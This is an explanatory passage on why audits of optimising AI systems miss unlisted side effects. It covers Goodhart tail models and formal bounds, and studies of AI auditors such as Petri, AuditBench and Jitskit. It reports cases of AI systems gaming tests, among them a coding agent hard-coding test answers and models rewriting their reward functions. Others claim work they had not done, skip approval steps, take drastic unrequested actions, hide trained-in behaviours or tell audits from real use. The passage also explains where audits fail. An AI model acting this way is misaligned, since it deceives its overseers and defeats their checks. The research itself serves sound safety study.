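A comparison covers only what the software records and the auditor saves. Pysklo and colleagues leave notifications, usage analytics and caching out of their copies because the agent cannot see these features and the researchers consider them irrelevant to the evaluation. But if an agent asks a coworker twice for dinner money, the extra notification may be the main harm to the coworker.

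Some changes are easy to miss even inside a computer. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) describes tools that may report only "success" and leave out their side effects. Its instructions for an AI reviewer include the warning that "thin feedback does not prove nothing else changed". If the auditor forgets to save a table or, in the warehouse, to install a sensor on a bearing, the system passes the audit without any warning, as it would with an ordinary checklist.

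Audits can also miss delayed effects. Pysklo and colleagues take the second snapshot when the run ends, and so does Khurdi, whose test environment is then deleted. The conveyors seize up months later. A comparison could still show the cause if it included the warehouse calendar, but the auditor would have to recognise that the missing maintenance slots will lead to a breakdown.

Within the recorded state, audits usually struggle because they find too many differences, many of them harmless traces of useful work. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that coding agents left unrequested test or draft files in up to 79% of runs on system tasks, and modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of runs on file-management tasks. These are the highest rates, so typical rates are lower. If a comparison raises the same alarm for a leftover draft and a damaged file, it soon produces more alarms than anyone will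 read.

Auditors therefore exclude some differences from the comparison. *CUA-Gym* (2026), a set of training environments for agents that use computers, leaves out fields such as the time when someone last viewed an item, because otherwise looking at a page would count as a change. Comparing files at too fine a level also produces false alarms. In *RecreationWorld* (2026), a comparison of file hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's bytes, marked four output images as different from the originals, although two were identical pixel for pixel. Decoding the images removed these false alarms, but whether the program's window had returned to the right state needed a separate check, because comparing files could not show it. Each exclusion makes the results easier to read, but a real change in whatever is excluded can go unnoticed.

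People also disagree about what the user has permitted. Three annotators reviewed a sample of changes from *Task Success Is Not Enough*, and on some changes they reached no majority. On the 78 where they did, the majority agreed with the benchmark 72 times. Counting only changes visible outside the workspace halves the share of runs with a violation, to 7.6%.

These difficulties grow with the breadth of the task. The payment task should add three requests to one table, so a fourth stands out. The scheduler's job is to rewrite the warehouse calendar, so anyone listing its permitted changes would start by allowing changes to the calendar. The lost maintenance slots would then appear in the comparison among hundreds of legitimate changes. Whoever writes the list would have to think of maintenance in order to forbid removing those slots.

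Even a change that the comparison flags may not look extreme. In one of Khurdi's runs, an agent reassigned 189 cases outside its task, and the run still received the lowest severity rating. Khurdi assigns each kind of change a fixed severity and rates the run by its most severe change, so 189 reassignments count the same as one. To find extremes, an auditor would also have to measure how far each recorded variable moved.

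## Does the gap widen as the optimiser becomes more capable?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* when people cannot hold all of its options in mind. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in the online alignment reference Arbital, starts with the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's every move could play at least as well by making the same moves, so a weaker player cannot predict them all.

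An audit fails when the system has options that the auditor hasn't listed. Whether it does depends on the domain as well as the system. Unpredictable moves alone don't make an audit fail. A spectator who can't guess Deep Blue's next move can still list every legal one, and knows that the game will end in a win, a loss or a draw. Arbital gives tic-tac-toe as an example of a domain that people can contain, because even a perfect player cannot beat someone who knows the basic strategy. A scheduler that cannot edit the calendar is similarly limited.

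A system that is less competent than people overall can still surprise them if it searches a part of the space of options that they find hard to handle. Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description. For example, Dantzig's diet program contained far less knowledge about food than his doctor had, yet it surprised him by recommending 200 bouillon cubes a day. The capability gap can therefore be wide even when the optimiser's general ability is low, and greater general ability need not widen it.

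In the strong form of uncontainability, the agent also knows facts that people don't, so people would not recognise its plan as good even if they saw it. Someone in the eleventh century could understand cooling a house with river water, but not a sketch of an air conditioner. Once the machine was running, they could feel the room getting cooler, but they would have no reason to check the ozone layer, which some refrigerants damage. In a case like this, the postcondition remains easy to test, while the frame condition becomes much harder to test.

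### Thin and heavy tails

A simple model gives some idea of how much a larger search increases side effects. Suppose an optimiser draws policies at random and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and a more capable optimiser makes more draws. Each policy also has a side effect, measured as how far it moves some omitted variable. If score and side effect are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, policies that score one standard deviation above the mean have side effects that average half a standard deviation above the mean.

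*Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives the expected highest score among n such policies as approximately

(0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)^4.

This is about 3.24 standard deviations for 1,000 policies and 4.87 for a million. The winning policy's expected side effect is half as large, about 1.6 and 2.4 standard deviations. About 5% of random policies have a side effect beyond 1.6, and just under 1% have one beyond 2.4, so an auditor who tried a few hundred random policies would already have seen side effects this large. If the variable is on the list, a 50% safety margin covers the thousandfold increase in search. The thin-tailed case therefore gives the argument little support.

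Now suppose the side effect follows a Pareto distribution with index 2, so the probability that it exceeds x is 1/x² for any x above 1. A value of √n or more occurs about once in n draws, so the largest of n side effects is typically around √n.

| Policies searched | Thin tail: expected side effect of the best-scoring policy | Heavy tail: typical largest side effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6 standard deviations | 32 times the minimum |
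| 1,000,000 | 2.4 standard deviations | 1,000 times the minimum |
| Increase | 1.5 times | 32 times |

An auditor who has seen a thousand policies of this kind can tell almost nothing about the worst of a million. The heavy-tailed column shows the largest side effect among all the candidates, but the optimiser will choose that candidate only if the side effect raises its score. In the warehouse example the side effect does raise the score, because the stolen hours are used to ship parcels.

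*Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once people make it a target. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a post on an alignment forum, models this with a proxy U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. Optimising means selecting for high U. If V and X are both normally distributed, extreme values of either are so improbable that the top outcomes contain a moderate amount of each, and V keeps rising with U, but more slowly. If X has a heavier tail than V, selecting for high U selects almost entirely for high X.

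*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a version of this. Suppose V and X are independent, V has a finite mean, and X is *subexponential*, which roughly means that when two draws have a very large sum, one of them accounts for nearly all of it. If the tail of V is also sufficiently thinner than the tail of X, then

E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞.

Selecting very hard on the proxy therefore yields no more true value than choosing at random. Mild selection increases true value, but harder selection loses that gain, much as true utility rose and then fell in the three-attribute example.

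For the outcome to be disastrous, rather than just no better than random, the error has to be statistically dependent on the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the error follows a power law, the proxy can become negatively correlated with the goal. It also constructs a case in which the expected goal falls without limit under optimisation, although the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the error and the goal are independent. In one of its examples, the error follows a Pareto distribution with index 2 and large errors tend to occur where the goal is low, so optimising the proxy lowers the goal.

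In a review attached to the forum post, the reviewer doubts that independent errors describe the usual worry, which is that people choose a proxy because it works in ordinary conditions, and it then fails in conditions of a different kind. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, for example, but not in a world with more imitation faces than real ones. If the reviewer is right, the tails of ordinary data may not help an auditor predict what a stronger optimiser will do.

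Some evidence about which tail applies comes from reward models, the networks that learn to predict human ratings and that developers use as the proxy when they train language models. *Catastrophic Goodhart* measured the tails of reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, which is good news for that kind of proxy. This doesn't show whether the error is also light-tailed for wear on a bearing or the load on a power line. Physical limits also matter. Maintenance can't fall below zero hours, however large the search, but the damage from a fire in a neglected conveyor has no such nearby limit.

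The auditor may be unable to produce some kinds of policy at all, and neither tail describes these. Suppose the auditor builds the list of variables by generating sample plans and noting what they change. If one sample in a million is of a certain kind, the auditor needs about three million samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. But if the generator treats the calendar as fixed, no number of samples will include a plan that edits it.

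This case supports the argument most strongly because it holds whatever the tails look like. But it covers only the plans that the auditor invents, not the ones that the finished scheduler produces in the test.

### How much would a safe objective have to specify?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy imagine a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and earns reward for having few outages and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then edits the simulator to keep passing the tests. An incompetent agent would be unlikely to do such harm, because it would struggle to get even one change accepted into the code.

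Their first theorem puts a minimum on how much a proxy must convey about what people want if a fully capable agent is to maximise it safely:

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ b).

- I(r\*; r̂) is the mutual information between the true reward r\* and the proxy r̂. It measures in bits how much the proxy reveals about what people want, and a designer who builds the proxy from a message of fixed length needs a message at least this long.
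- V† is the safety threshold. Average true reward below it counts as catastrophic.
- b is a baseline. It is the average true reward, plus half a standard deviation, when a fully capable agent maximises the best objective that contains no information about what people want. Marklund and colleagues expect it to be close to zero.
- p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. Attainability is the chance that a capable agent aiming at one particular outcome achieves it, averaged over the environments it might face.
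- D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probabilities. Here it equals V† log₂(V†/b) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − b)).

The threshold may be no higher than what the best policy would achieve if its designer knew nothing about the environment or people's wishes. For example, a robot with a random, untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.

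A toy case shows why the bound is a product. Each outcome is safe with probability b, independently of the others, and p is one in a million. The outcomes are divided at random into a million groups. When the agent starts work, only one group is attainable, and the designer could not have known which. The agent picks the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward.

If the proxy contained no information about safety, this outcome would be safe with probability b. To raise that probability to V† in one group, the proxy needs at least D bits of information about that group. Because the groups are independent, those bits don't help with any other group, so a million groups need about a million times as many. In effect, the designer has to supply a long list of safe outcomes as fallbacks, because most of them will turn out to be impossible.

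With a threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million, D is 0.5 log₂ 50 + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.33 bits. The proxy must therefore contain at least 2.33 million bits, which is 291 kilobytes, less than the plain text of a typical novel. With an attainability of one in a billion, the minimum is 291 megabytes. Neither amount looks prohibitive for a company that trains large models, although much of its training data contains no information about what people want.

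Marklund and colleagues reach an impractically large total by choosing other inputs. They suggest that specifying a single outcome, a complete record of what the coding agent will observe, might take terabytes, and that a sufficient contingency plan might list millions or billions of outcomes. But D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long each description is. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, singling out a safe one takes fewer than seven bits, however long its full description. For D to reach a terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, the baseline would have to be about one in 2 to the power of 16 trillion. The strength of the bound therefore depends on inputs that the paper illustrates but doesn't measure.

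The theorem also suggests a limit on what an audit can add, though the paper does not draw this inference. The result of a pass/fail test conveys at most one bit, and an average of only 0.47 bits if the chance of passing is 90%. A designer would therefore need at least 2.33 million tests to obtain 2.33 million bits from the results alone. But the tests themselves also contain information. Whoever writes a test for maintenance hours puts information about people's wishes into it before anyone runs it.

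The assumption that different outcomes have independent rewards is a more serious problem. Under it, an auditor who learns that a plan with no maintenance is terrible learns nothing about another plan that differs by one parcel. Theorem 2 relaxes this assumption by dividing outcomes into cells, with equal rewards within a cell and independent rewards between cells. p then becomes the attainability of the most attainable cell. Suppose one cell contains every plan that leaves six hours of maintenance, and the scheduler can reach that cell nine times out of ten. With the other inputs unchanged, the bound falls from 2.33 million bits to 2.6 bits.

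Marklund and colleagues doubt that generalising helps so much. They point out that if each plan leads to exactly one outcome, and the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, then the cell is no easier to attain than any one of its members. The second condition is plausible for narrow cells but much less plausible for a broad one like the six hours of maintenance, because those hours can be arranged in many ways and a busy week rules out only some of them.

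*From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, a post that summarises two papers, describes another family of lower bounds, on how much people and AI systems must communicate before they approximately agree on a set of objectives. In the worst case, the communication required rises with the number of objectives and, under fairly natural assumptions, with the number of states of the world that the objectives depend on. For systems with limited computing power that must agree about rare events, it can grow exponentially in the number of states. The post recommends concentrating on the situations most critical for safety, because nobody can cover every situation.

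These results describe limiting cases. Theorem 1 assumes an agent that knows its environment and maximises perfectly, so it takes experiments to find out how far below perfection the trouble starts and whether it starts gradually.

### What experiments have found

Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt made an early systematic attempt to answer this question in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They built four environments (road traffic, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid) and trained agents on nine flawed proxies. They varied the agents' capability by changing network size, how fine-grained the available actions were, observation noise and training length. With five of the nine proxies, more capable agents earned more proxy reward and less true reward, and in four cases the change was abrupt.

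One of the traffic cases resembles the warehouse. The agent controls a car that is about to merge onto a busy highway. Its proxy reward is the average speed of all the cars, while the true reward depends on their average journey time. Smaller networks merged, but larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, because merging slows down the more numerous cars on the highway. Stopping raised the average speed, but the stopped car made no progress. A tester who had studied only the smaller networks would have seen ordinary merging and had little reason to measure waiting time on the ramp.

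These were small networks in simulators, and greater capability did not always hurt. In one Riverraid case, it did not. Later studies use language models and mostly look at reward hacking. They measure how far a score departs from what people wanted rather than how far an unlisted variable has moved, so their evidence about side effects is indirect.

Some of this later evidence instead shows the gap narrowing as models become more capable. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see a written specification and a set of tests for individual features. Hidden tests combined those features but added no requirements beyond the specification. The agents scored close to perfect on the visible tests, almost regardless of model. Stronger models did clearly better on the hidden tests,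 so the gap between the two scores shrank with capability, though it did not disappear.

More search did not have the same effect. Zhao and colleagues found that the gap never closed as agents kept revising their programs, and in several settings the worst cases became worse. Larger programs also had larger gaps. At the 90th percentile, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code, although program size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

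One run shows how extra search can make the result worse. OpenAI's coding agent Codex had to write a C compiler. At one point it produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it produced a program that recognised the visible test files and printed stored answers, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure ranked candidates by their score on the visible tests, so it kept the second program and dropped the first. Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent had built features that worked separately but failed together, which may reflect a lack of skill as much as a flaw in the proxy.

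"More capable" can therefore mean two things with opposite effects. A model that is better at programming tends to build what the specification asks for, while more search against a fixed set of tests gives any model more chances to find something that satisfies only the tests. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, resembles more search. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared closely related models to isolate the effect of this training. According to Zhao and colleagues, it found that the training raised the exploit rate from 0.6% to 13.9%.

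The number of attempts within a single test also matters. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five language models played ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row, with memory of earlier games, in an environment where they could find the hidden solution. Two models never cheated. The other three often took several games to discover how to cheat, and then almost always did it again. An audit that stopped after two games would have recorded many of these runs as honest.

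Abrupt changes are less worrying if something measurable comes first. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) looked for such a precursor by measuring how well models that solve coding tasks understand what their automatic evaluator will accept and how this differs from the intended task. In the environment it studied, visible reward hacking appeared only once this understanding was measurable. But a model can have the understanding without hacking, so a high score does not show that a model will exploit its evaluator, only that it could. In three model families, the instruction-tuned versions scored higher than the base versions (0.82 against 0.65 for Llama 3), and the study suggests that safety behaviour partly holds the hacking back.

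It is still uncertain how strong this evidence is. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) rates the evidence on reward hacking as a consistent but weak positive signal, based on two studies. In one of them, Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to do so. This happened in under 1% of cases, and retraining didn't eliminate it. According to the review, such a sequence of tasks may not arise in ordinary training.

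### The auditor's advantages

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) found that testers become less effective once the system they are testing is more capable than they are. A weaker auditor may still be useful, because its job is different from the optimiser's.

Checking an outcome can be much easier than finding it. A mathematician may need years to find a proof, but a simple program can check it if it is written in formal notation. The fake compiler was an ingenious way to pass the visible tests, but anyone could have exposed it by compiling one new program. In the warehouse, finding the fastest plan may take millions of trials, but counting its maintenance hours takes a minute.

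Alignment researchers disagree about how far this advantage extends. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* describes this as a crux between John Wentworth and both Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, who disagree about whether people could use an untrustworthy AI to do alignment research. If judging a proposal is substantially easier than producing one, people can pick out the good proposals. According to the post, more elaborate plans are likely to have larger effects and be harder to judge, though some very good plans, such as formal proofs, are easier to check than poor ones. Checking for side effects is also easy only once someone has asked the right question. The compiler's testers could use the specification to decide what to try next, but nothing in the scheduler's task mentions maintenance.

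The auditor also has to examine only one policy, the one the company deploys, even if the optimiser compared a million. The auditor can run that policy, read its plans and compare them with last year's. This answers much of the worry about regions whose policies the auditor could never have generated.

Pan and colleagues proposed a way to automate such an inspection. A detector measures how much an unknown policy's actions differ from those of a trusted one, and flags the unknown policy if the difference is large. Their first detectors had mixed results. One difficulty is that a company buys a new scheduler because it will act differently from the old one, so a large difference may be the intended improvement.

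Even one policy can produce a great deal of behaviour. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* reports proofs that an auditor can efficiently verify safety over any fixed, finite period, and that no procedure can verify it for every possible agent over an unlimited period. The first result is encouraging for short tasks, but verifying the scheduler over its two simulated weeks would miss the conveyor failures, which happen later. Language models complicate auditing further because they write a new plan for every request and may change their behaviour as they gain experience, as the Wordle players did.

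Finally, a more capable system may understand the intended task better. The scheduler learned only from parcels and accuracy, so it had no information about what the free hours were for. A language model in the same job could read the word "maintenance" in the calendar and leave those hours alone without being told to. This fits the results of Zhao and colleagues, in which stronger models were better at working out what a set of simple tests was meant to achieve. If greater capability mainly improves this understanding, the gap could narrow even as the number of available options grows.

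However, systems seem to develop an understanding of the task and of the evaluator together, and can use either. Which one a system uses probably depends on what its training rewarded when the two conflicted. Zhao and colleagues tried to reduce the conflict by letting the agents see tests that combined features. On a database task, the gap fell from 35 percentage points to 9 because the agents had a reason to make the features work together. On the C compiler, it rose by 25 points because the larger set of tests imposed conflicting requirements on code that was already hard to get right. On several other tasks, it barely changed.

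## Can AI auditors find what human auditors do not imagine?

An AI auditor is a language model that designs and runs tests on another system. It can try many more situations than a human team and read every plan the system produces, and it probably has more information about conveyor maintenance than the managers who overlooked that maintenance. How much this helps with unlisted variables depends on how much of the audit humans still decide in advance.

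### The steps of an AI audit

Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025, is one of the leading AI auditing tools. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues note in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) that AI companies already include findings from such tools in the reports they publish with new models. Petri uses three language models. The *target* is the model under test. The *auditor model* invents a scenario, plays the user and writes the result of every tool call the target makes. The *judge* reads the transcript afterwards and scores the target's behaviour.

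Suppose the warehouse company hands its scheduling to a language model and audits it with Petri.

| Step | What the models do | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | The auditor model reads a "seed instruction" describing the kind of audit | The seeds (Petri 2.0 comes with 181) |
| Hypotheses | It works out how the fault in the seed might appear in a warehouse | Usually the fault itself, through the seed |
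| Test situations | It invents orders, staff and a calendar | Which tools and background material it gets |
| Runs | The target makes plans, and the auditor model writes what happens next | The number of turns (30 or 60 in recent studies) |
| Judge | A separate model gives scores from 1 to 10 | The scoring categories |
| Report | The scores bring some transcripts to the top | How many transcripts to read, and what to do about them |

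The seeds and scoring categories are lists, like a human auditor's checklist. A seed about whether the scheduler would lie to its managers is unlikely to lead anyone to the lost maintenance hours. A judge whose categories cover deception and sabotage will probably not flag them either, because a plan with parcels in every slot looks like good work.

The runs are also limited because the auditor model writes the tool results. The simulated conveyors wear out only if the model includes wear in those results. A physical simulator or a working copy of the real software avoids this limit because it produces consequences that nobody had to imagine.

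### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurement of whether an AI auditor can form the right hypothesis itself. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictitious assistant, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost any conversation, but others appear only in special circumstances. For example, one version gives purely positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treats everyone else normally, and another fakes solutions to impossible programming problems.

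They made four models for each behaviour, 56 in total. They taught the behaviour with either 40,000 documents describing it or 3,000 conversations in which the assistant displayed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess when questioned. The stronger method also penalised the confessions that earlier questioning had produced.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It was told to identify the planted behaviour, without any hint about what it was. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens (short pieces of text), then listed ten guesses. Another model decided whether any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this 16 times for each target with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

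| Tools | Runs with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Chat and "honesty steering", which alters the target's internal activity | 22.3% |
| Chat and one of three unusual ways of prompting the target | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three, with a second model writing many varied prompts | 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0% |

The best tool gave the target raw text to continue, without the format of a conversation. Its 58.0% average hides a large difference between models. It reached 86.6% or 82.6% on the models trained with documents, depending on the training against confession, which implies an average of only about 31% on the models trained with conversations. On the hardest group, the models trained with conversations and given the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri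 and colleagues warn that nobody knows which kind of training best approximates how hard future models will be to audit.

Allowing ten guesses per run is also generous. With chat alone, the auditor identified one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. At that rate, a company would need 11 runs for an even chance of one correct guess, and would have to check 110 guesses without knowing which, if any, was right.

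### Why useful tools did not always help

Petri's summaries made the auditor slightly worse overall, but the effect varied by behaviour. In 17 of 64 runs, the auditor using chat alone exposed the model that gives in to users when they are wrong, and the summaries raised this to 41. For the model that withholds information to protect animals, the number fell from 60 to 37. Sheshadri and colleagues had run Petri with its default seeds, which mostly cover high-stakes opportunities for sabotage. Auditors who read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those without them. In half of these runs, they used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which auditors without the summaries almost never raised. Summaries focused mostly on sabotage had drawn attention away from other faults that the auditor could find on its own.

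Other tools failed because the auditor hardly used them or used them poorly. It never tried raw text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could force the target to begin an answer with chosen words, it often chose words the target would probably have said anyway. This explains much of the improvement when a second model wrote the prompts, since the auditor no longer had to choose to use the tool and use it well.

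The remaining problem was turning evidence into a hypothesis, which matters most for unlisted variables. One tool translates a model's internal activity into readable features. On the model that fakes programming solutions, it showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The auditor saw these but kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The Petri summaries of another model described it growing more enthusiastic during a conversation. This was the planted behaviour, but the auditor mistook it for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Similarly, an auditor looking at the scheduler's full calendar still has to realise that some hours should have been empty.

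Sometimes a tool supplied an idea that the auditor lacked. With chat alone, the auditor rarely discovered the target's favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. One of the prompting tools makes the target write the user's next message instead of its own answer, and the target wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. These messages gave the auditor the idea of comparing how the target treated people from different companies, so nobody had to think of it beforehand. The auditor then found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

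### How planted faults differ from side effects

AuditBench's auditor knew that there was something to find, whereas a company's auditor doesn't and has to be able to conclude that a system is fine. Sheshadri and colleagues also left the base model's existing quirks in place, so some guesses scored as wrong may have described real faults. They could score the auditor only because they knew the answer, so no similar test can measure how often auditors miss variables that nobody has thought of.

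The planted behaviours are also traits of a conversational assistant, so an auditor can find them by talking to it. The loss of maintenance is a by-product of optimisation, and an auditor who only interviewed the scheduler could miss it, because the evidence is in the calendar and the machines.

Some of these differences made AuditBench easier than a real audit. So did the narrow training used to implant the behaviours, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that emerges gradually. Other differences made it harder, since the targets had learned to hide their behaviour, which an honest scheduler does not do. A larger model than Haiku might also have done better. The 58% is therefore not an estimate of how many side effects an AI auditor would catch.

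### Auditors that read the specification

*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditor that looks for by-products of real optimisation. The paper's system, Jitskit, uses coding agents to write a complete key-value store, a program that saves data under a key and returns it on request. People specify the hardware, the workload and the required properties. The agents then revise the program over many rounds to make it faster, and each version must pass a set of correctness tests before its speed counts.

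Specifications of this kind leave a lot out. One set an 8 GB memory budget for a store, and the first working version used all 8 GB while idle, then ran out of memory within 30 seconds of starting the test. The specification's author had assumed any reasonable program would leave some memory free.

Every few rounds, an auditor agent reads the whole program, compares it with the specification and looks for behaviour that passes the tests but violates the specification's evident purpose. When it finds any, it writes a new test that every later version must pass. In one run, the coding agent removed the usual method of spreading keys across memory and used each key directly as a position. This made the store 17% faster but worked only because the keys in the test data were closely packed whole numbers. The auditor added a test that scrambled the keys, and the coding agent had to put a real method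 back.

The shortcut is a fault only if real keys will not be closely packed. Liu and colleagues point out that if users intend the keys to be closely packed, the right response is to write this into the specification and allow the shortcut. The auditor can notice that a program depends on an unstated assumption, but people have to decide whether the assumption is acceptable.

Most of the nine shortcuts that Liu and colleagues catalogue are reward hacks, but one is a side effect in the strict sense. A script reserved 24 GB of memory on the host machine and never released it. This didn't harm the store, so no test of the store would have detected it. The remedy was a frame condition, which compared the machine's settings before and after each run and reversed any undeclared change.

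Reading the code was not enough to find every fault. In one of the nine cases, the program stored only one bit per key, to record that the key existed, and made up each value on request. The benchmark had generated its values from the keys, so the answers looked right, and the measured speed rose 37-fold. In another case, about 3 of every 675 million reads could return a half-written value. Liu and colleagues report that ten passes of code auditing missed this fault and the correctness tests revealed it, although their case study lists it among the faults the auditor caught.

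Liu and colleagues later compared the finished stores with what a real deployment would need and found more gaps. None of the stores cleared out old data, because their logs never filled up during the 30-second speed test. Several would shut themselves down some time after the test period, and one silently overwrote old entries. These faults closely resemble the scheduler's, which two simulated weeks were also too short to show. The researchers contrast the new stores with FASTER, an established store that reclaims space continuously. An older system can reveal unstated requirements, because its developers have usually met problems that the new specification doesn't mention.

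An AI auditor that compared the warehouse scheduler only with its specification would find no conflict, because the specification covers only parcels and accuracy. But the auditor could also read the conveyor manufacturer's manual, last year's calendar and the technicians' contracts, and any of these would give it reason to think the free hours had a purpose. AI auditors therefore have their clearest advantage with variables that are well known elsewhere but that nobody wrote down for this project. They help less with variables that no document connects to the task.

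### Auditors that look for loopholes

An AI auditor can also look for gaps by trying to exploit them. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 20 very long programming tasks. Before release, they told agents to look for blind spots in each task's tests instead of doing the task, and found and patched 12 exploits. They then recorded 1,300 runs by ordinary agents. With a language model's help in reviewing them, they identified 132 runs in which the agent had submitted a deliberate bypass. None of these earned any reward.

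This is a good result, but it counts only the bypasses that the reviewers could recognise. Desai and colleagues say they have not measured how many they missed, and that "coverage is bounded by the audit's adversarial creativity". The same limit applies more strongly to side effects. When an agent finds an exploit, it receives a reward for work it hasn't done, which signals that the search has succeeded. It gets no such signal when it finds a plan that people would regret.

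In four of the tasks, a second kind of AI check could look for problems beyond the scripted tests by having an agent open the finished application in a browser and use it as a customer would. One copy of the chat service Slack had passed the tests of its server and message protocols, but the browser agent found that users got stuck in the registration window and couldn't reach the chat. The agent worked from a human rubric of things a user should be able to do. The rubric didn't need an item about registration windows, because a user stuck in one can't do the other things on the list. Broad measures of whether people can still do what they need to may therefore cover many specific failures, but only those that appear while the agent is using the application.

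### How context and realism change the result

Small changes in what people tell an AI auditor can strongly affect what it finds. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) ran Petri on coding tasks with two auditor models and two targets. They measured three behaviours, including reward hacking, and ran most combinations 20 times.

Without extra material, Grok 4.5's average score for reward hacking was 1.7 out of 10 when GPT-5.6 Sol was the auditor and 4.8 when Grok 4.5 audited itself. A company that had used only GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor would have reported much less reward hacking.

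Slater and colleagues then gave the auditors a real codebase as inspiration, and the earlier figure of 4.8 fell to 1.3. When they instead provided transcripts of the target attempting a related benchmark, along with the benchmark's abstract, reward hacking scores rose for all four pairs of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. The abstract alone produced most of the same increase, so its description of the fault had evidently helped the auditors more than the examples of the target's behaviour.

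This is bad news for finding unlisted variables, because the auditor has no description of the fault. But the finding is narrow. The transcripts had no such effect when Slater and colleagues used another team's description of reward hacking, and neither resource had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours. The three judge models also agreed only moderately.

Realism affects the outcome too. Ahlqvist and colleagues measured it by showing the target a transcript of an audit next to one from real use and asking which was more realistic. A target that couldn't tell them apart would choose the audit 50% of the time. With ordinary Petri audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the audit 10% of the time and GPT-5.5 only 1%. The researchers then had the auditor model draft several versions of each step and revise them after criticism from a copy of the target. The rates rose to 26% and 6%, still far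 below 50%.

The more realistic audits were longer and more gradual, with fewer blatant invitations to misbehave, and they revealed different faults. Sonnet 4.6 went along more often with harmful requests embedded in routine work. Claude Opus 4.8 more often skipped approval steps and claimed to have done work it hadn't. In the less realistic audits, GPT-5.5 had sometimes taken drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. The realistic audits rarely created the situations that led to this, so its overall score for concerning behaviour fell. Neither kind of audit alone would have found all of these faults.

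Researchers usually want tests to be realistic so that a model doesn't realise it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Realism also matters for an honest scheduler, because a test can show damage only to things it includes. For example, Opus 4.8 skipped approval steps that the more realistic instructions had added.

Making audits more realistic also makes the auditor follow its brief less closely. With GPT-5.5 as the target, the score for following the brief fell from 0.88 to 0.73. Ahlqvist and colleagues also tried using a similar amount of computing power for longer audits with several branches. The worst branches contained more concerning behaviour than the realistic audits but were much less convincing. A company with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between searching widely and testing under believable conditions.

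### Is an equally capable auditor enough?

If the danger comes from a capability gap, one remedy is an auditor as capable as the optimiser. It could produce and understand the same kinds of plan, which would solve much of the problem of outcomes that a weaker auditor could never have generated. Jitskit comes close to this arrangement because Liu and colleagues ran it on a single model, Claude Opus 4.7, but the auditor still missed some of the faults. In the run they describe in detail, the auditor accounted for only about 1% of the cost, so a larger auditing budget might have helped.

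However, an auditor as capable as the optimiser still has less guidance. The optimiser reaches a plan that omits maintenance by following its score step by step, so it doesn't have to imagine the plan first. The auditor has no score that rises as it gets closer to something people would mind.

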